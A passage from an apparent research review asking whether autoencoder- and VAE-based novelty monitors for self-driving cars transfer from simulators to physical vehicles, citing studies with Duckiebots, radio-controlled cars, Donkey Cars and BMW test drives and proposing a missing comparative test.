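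Feng and colleagues got much better results from a detector based on optical flow, the apparent movement of each part of the image between frames. Switching datasets lowered its AUC by no more than 0.064. A road moves past the camera similarly in simulation and reality, even if its colours and textures differ. This detector scored the latent code instead of the reconstruction, so its success doesn't show that reconstruction loss would transfer as well.

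### Do high scores precede a physical car's crashes?

Researchers had already used autoencoders to make physical robots more cautious. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017), a robot relied on a neural network in familiar surroundings and switched to a safer driving method when an autoencoder classified the scene as novel. In familiar places, it drove 50% faster than with the safer method alone.

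That figure measures the speed gained by trusting the network, not the crashes predicted. A false alarm only slows this robot down, so it can tolerate many more false alarms than a car that responds by braking hard or handing control to a passenger.

*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) checked a similar alarm against recorded crashes. The alarm used a VAE's negative log-likelihood, which is closely related to reconstruction loss. The researchers trained their networks on a radio-controlled car's drives in one building and tested them on 29,138 short recordings from another.

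They compared it with a network trained on recorded collisions to predict when the car would crash. An alarm meant that the car asked a person for help, which the team assumed always prevented the crash. The table shows the share of crashes averted at different alarm rates, with a rough estimate for alarms at random moments.

| Share of time without human help | Random alarms | VAE score | Collision predictor |
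|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 24% | 85% |
| 60% | 40% | 18% | 80% |
| 70% | 30% | 13% | 74% |
| 80% | 20% | 9% | 65% |
| 90% | 10% | 8% | 51% |

The VAE did worse than random alarms at every rate, so its scores must have tended to be lower before crashes than at other times. One possible reason is that a wall fills most of a car's view just before the car hits it, and a plain surface is easy to reconstruct, so reconstruction loss could fall as the danger increases.

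This was a difficult test for a novelty score because the whole building was unfamiliar. The VAE had to separate dangerous scenes from harmless ones when all of them were new, which is different from detecting that a car has entered fog. But it was also poor at detecting the new building, since its scores for the two buildings overlapped considerably.

Adding the VAE score to the collision predictor made the predictions worse. With the car driving alone 80% of the time, the share of crashes averted fell from 65% to 36%. Using the VAE to redraw each image in the style of the training building instead raised the share slightly, from 65% to 67%. McAllister and colleagues argue that this works better because the redrawn image can lose irrelevant differences, such as the floor's colour, while keeping the obstacles.

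They had also tested the alarm on a simulated car, in an environment with the same layout as the training ones but different wall and floor textures. The VAE score did far worse than any other method there too. In this case, the simulator correctly indicated that the alarm would perform poorly on recordings from a physical car.

Two later studies used alarms to stop a Duckiebot, a small robot that drives around a model town. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas, Feng and colleagues, 2021), the robot drove towards an obstacle in its lane 40 times and hit it five times. In every run, at least one image taken before the robot stopped or crashed scored above the threshold, but in the five collisions the detector finished processing these images too late. The detector used the VAE's code instead of its reconstruction loss, but a slow reconstruction-based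 monitor would have the same problem.

Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Demo Abstract*, dropped confetti in front of a Duckiebot to imitate snow. An optical-flow detector stopped the robot before it could crash or leave the road. Without confetti, the robot reached the end of the track with no false alarm. The demonstration had no reported number of runs, so it gives no reliable failure or false-alarm rate. But the confetti was physically in front of the camera, so the test was more realistic than one using a digital snow effect.

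### Would a threshold set in simulation still work?

A reconstruction-loss threshold set in a simulator would probably need to be reset for a physical car. None of these studies tried using a simulator threshold on one. Amini and colleagues set theirs using images from the real car. Yuhas and colleagues trained their VAE mainly on nuScenes images, retrained it on images from the robot's track, and then set the threshold using more images from that track.

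Real images may be harder to reconstruct because they often contain more detail. Feng and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when the pixel values in an image are more varied. The average was 5.36 for the real training images and 4.66 for the simulated ones. If an autoencoder were trained only in the simulator, its training images would also lack the real camera's noise and colours.

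Even a modest change in loss on the physical car would change how many frames a fixed threshold flags. The table shows the effect on a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary simulated frames if every loss changed by the same percentage. It uses a gamma distribution with a shape of 15, as in the SelfOracle example.

| Change in loss on the physical car | Ordinary frames above the old threshold |
|---|---|
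| 20% lower | 0.4% |
| No change | 5% |
| 10% higher | 11% |
| 20% higher | 19% |
| 50% higher | 51% |

If losses were 20% lower, the monitor would raise few false alarms but miss more failures. If they were 50% higher, it would flag half of all ordinary frames.

Engineers can correct this by retraining the autoencoder on images from the physical car's ordinary drives and fitting a new threshold to other images from those drives. Without recorded failures from that car, they would still have to use the false-alarm rate accepted in the simulator, and they could not check whether it gives useful recall.

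Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella used a threshold from simulation to decide which configurations to test on the physical car. From the 86 configurations in which the simulated car had completed its lap, they selected those with network uncertainty above the median of all the simulated laps.

| Uncertainty in simulation | Failed on the physical car | Succeeded on the physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 21 | 21 |
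| Below the median | 4 | 40 |

The rule caught 84% of the physical car's failures and cut the number of physical tests by about half. It missed four failures, which made up 19% of the 21 laps on which the car left the track without recovering. The paper describes the missed failures as only 5%, counting them as a share of all 86 configurations.

The result suggests that uncertainty in simulation can identify conditions worth testing on the physical car. It doesn't show that the threshold would work as an alarm on that car, because both the threshold and the scores came from the simulator. The rule also classified each lap as a whole, so it didn't indicate when the car would fail.

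### Can monitors predict failures on real roads?

Researchers in Munich have predicted failures on real roads several seconds ahead, with a monitor that learned from earlier failures. They used recordings from BMW test cars and treated disengagements, when a person or an automatic safety system ends self-driving, as failures.

Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained an LSTM network on data from up to ten seconds before each disengagement. The network's only inputs were the car's state data and the number of objects the car had detected. It predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy.

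*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information* (2022) added a second network that used camera images. The image network learned to recognise difficult situations, such as crowded intersections, several seconds in advance. The state network detected sudden braking or swerving just before a failure. The monitor averaged the networks' failure probabilities. On 14 hours of self-driving, it predicted failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a 20% false positive rate.

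These results show that a real car's sensors can provide useful warning, but they don't show that reconstruction loss can. If an autoencoder's training images included many crowded intersections, it could reconstruct a new one well and raise no alarm, even if the driving system often struggled there. The Munich monitors could learn that such places were difficult because they were trained on examples of what happened next.

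A disengagement also differs from a crash or lane departure, because a cautious driver may take over when the car would have coped. This makes the seven-second figure hard to compare with lead times in the Udacity simulator, where nobody intervened before the car failed.

The false positive rate would be too high for a warning to a driver. The estimated rate for SelfOracle's VAE in bad weather, at its looser setting, is close to 20%. If the monitor judged consecutive ten-second stretches, a 20% rate would mean about 72 false alarms per hour of trouble-free driving.

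### What test is missing?

None of these studies tested the same reconstruction-based monitor on both a physical car and its simulated copy, counting how many failures it predicted on each. Such a test would need the same track layout, driving network design and scoring rules for both cars.

Researchers should score the physical car's alarms with the simulator's autoencoder and threshold to test whether a monitor can move directly from the simulator to the car. They should then retrain the autoencoder and reset the threshold on the physical car's images, and score the alarms again to test whether the method works on the car at all.

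The disturbances should also be physical. Researchers could dim the lights, spray water or use a fog machine, then reproduce those conditions in the simulator. Adding the same digital fog to both cars' images would leave out one of the main differences between simulation and reality.

The existing Donkey Car laps could provide an easy first test if the camera images are still available. The 206 physical failures with distorted images would be enough to estimate recall roughly. But each lap had one kind of distortion at one strength, so the reconstruction loss might be high from the first frame. The monitor would then detect the distortion without signaling when the car was about to leave the track.

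Measuring the false alarm rate would take much more ordinary driving. At top speed, 50 laps of the 11-metre track take less than seven minutes. A monitor that averaged 2.4 false alarms per hour would probably raise none in that time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below one per hour would take about three hours of driving without a false alarm, or nearly 1,400 laps.

Lead times on such a small track would still be hard to apply to a full-size car. At top speed, the Donkey Car covers more than a third of a lap (4.2 metres) in three seconds, so the bend where it leaves the track may not be in view three seconds before the failure.
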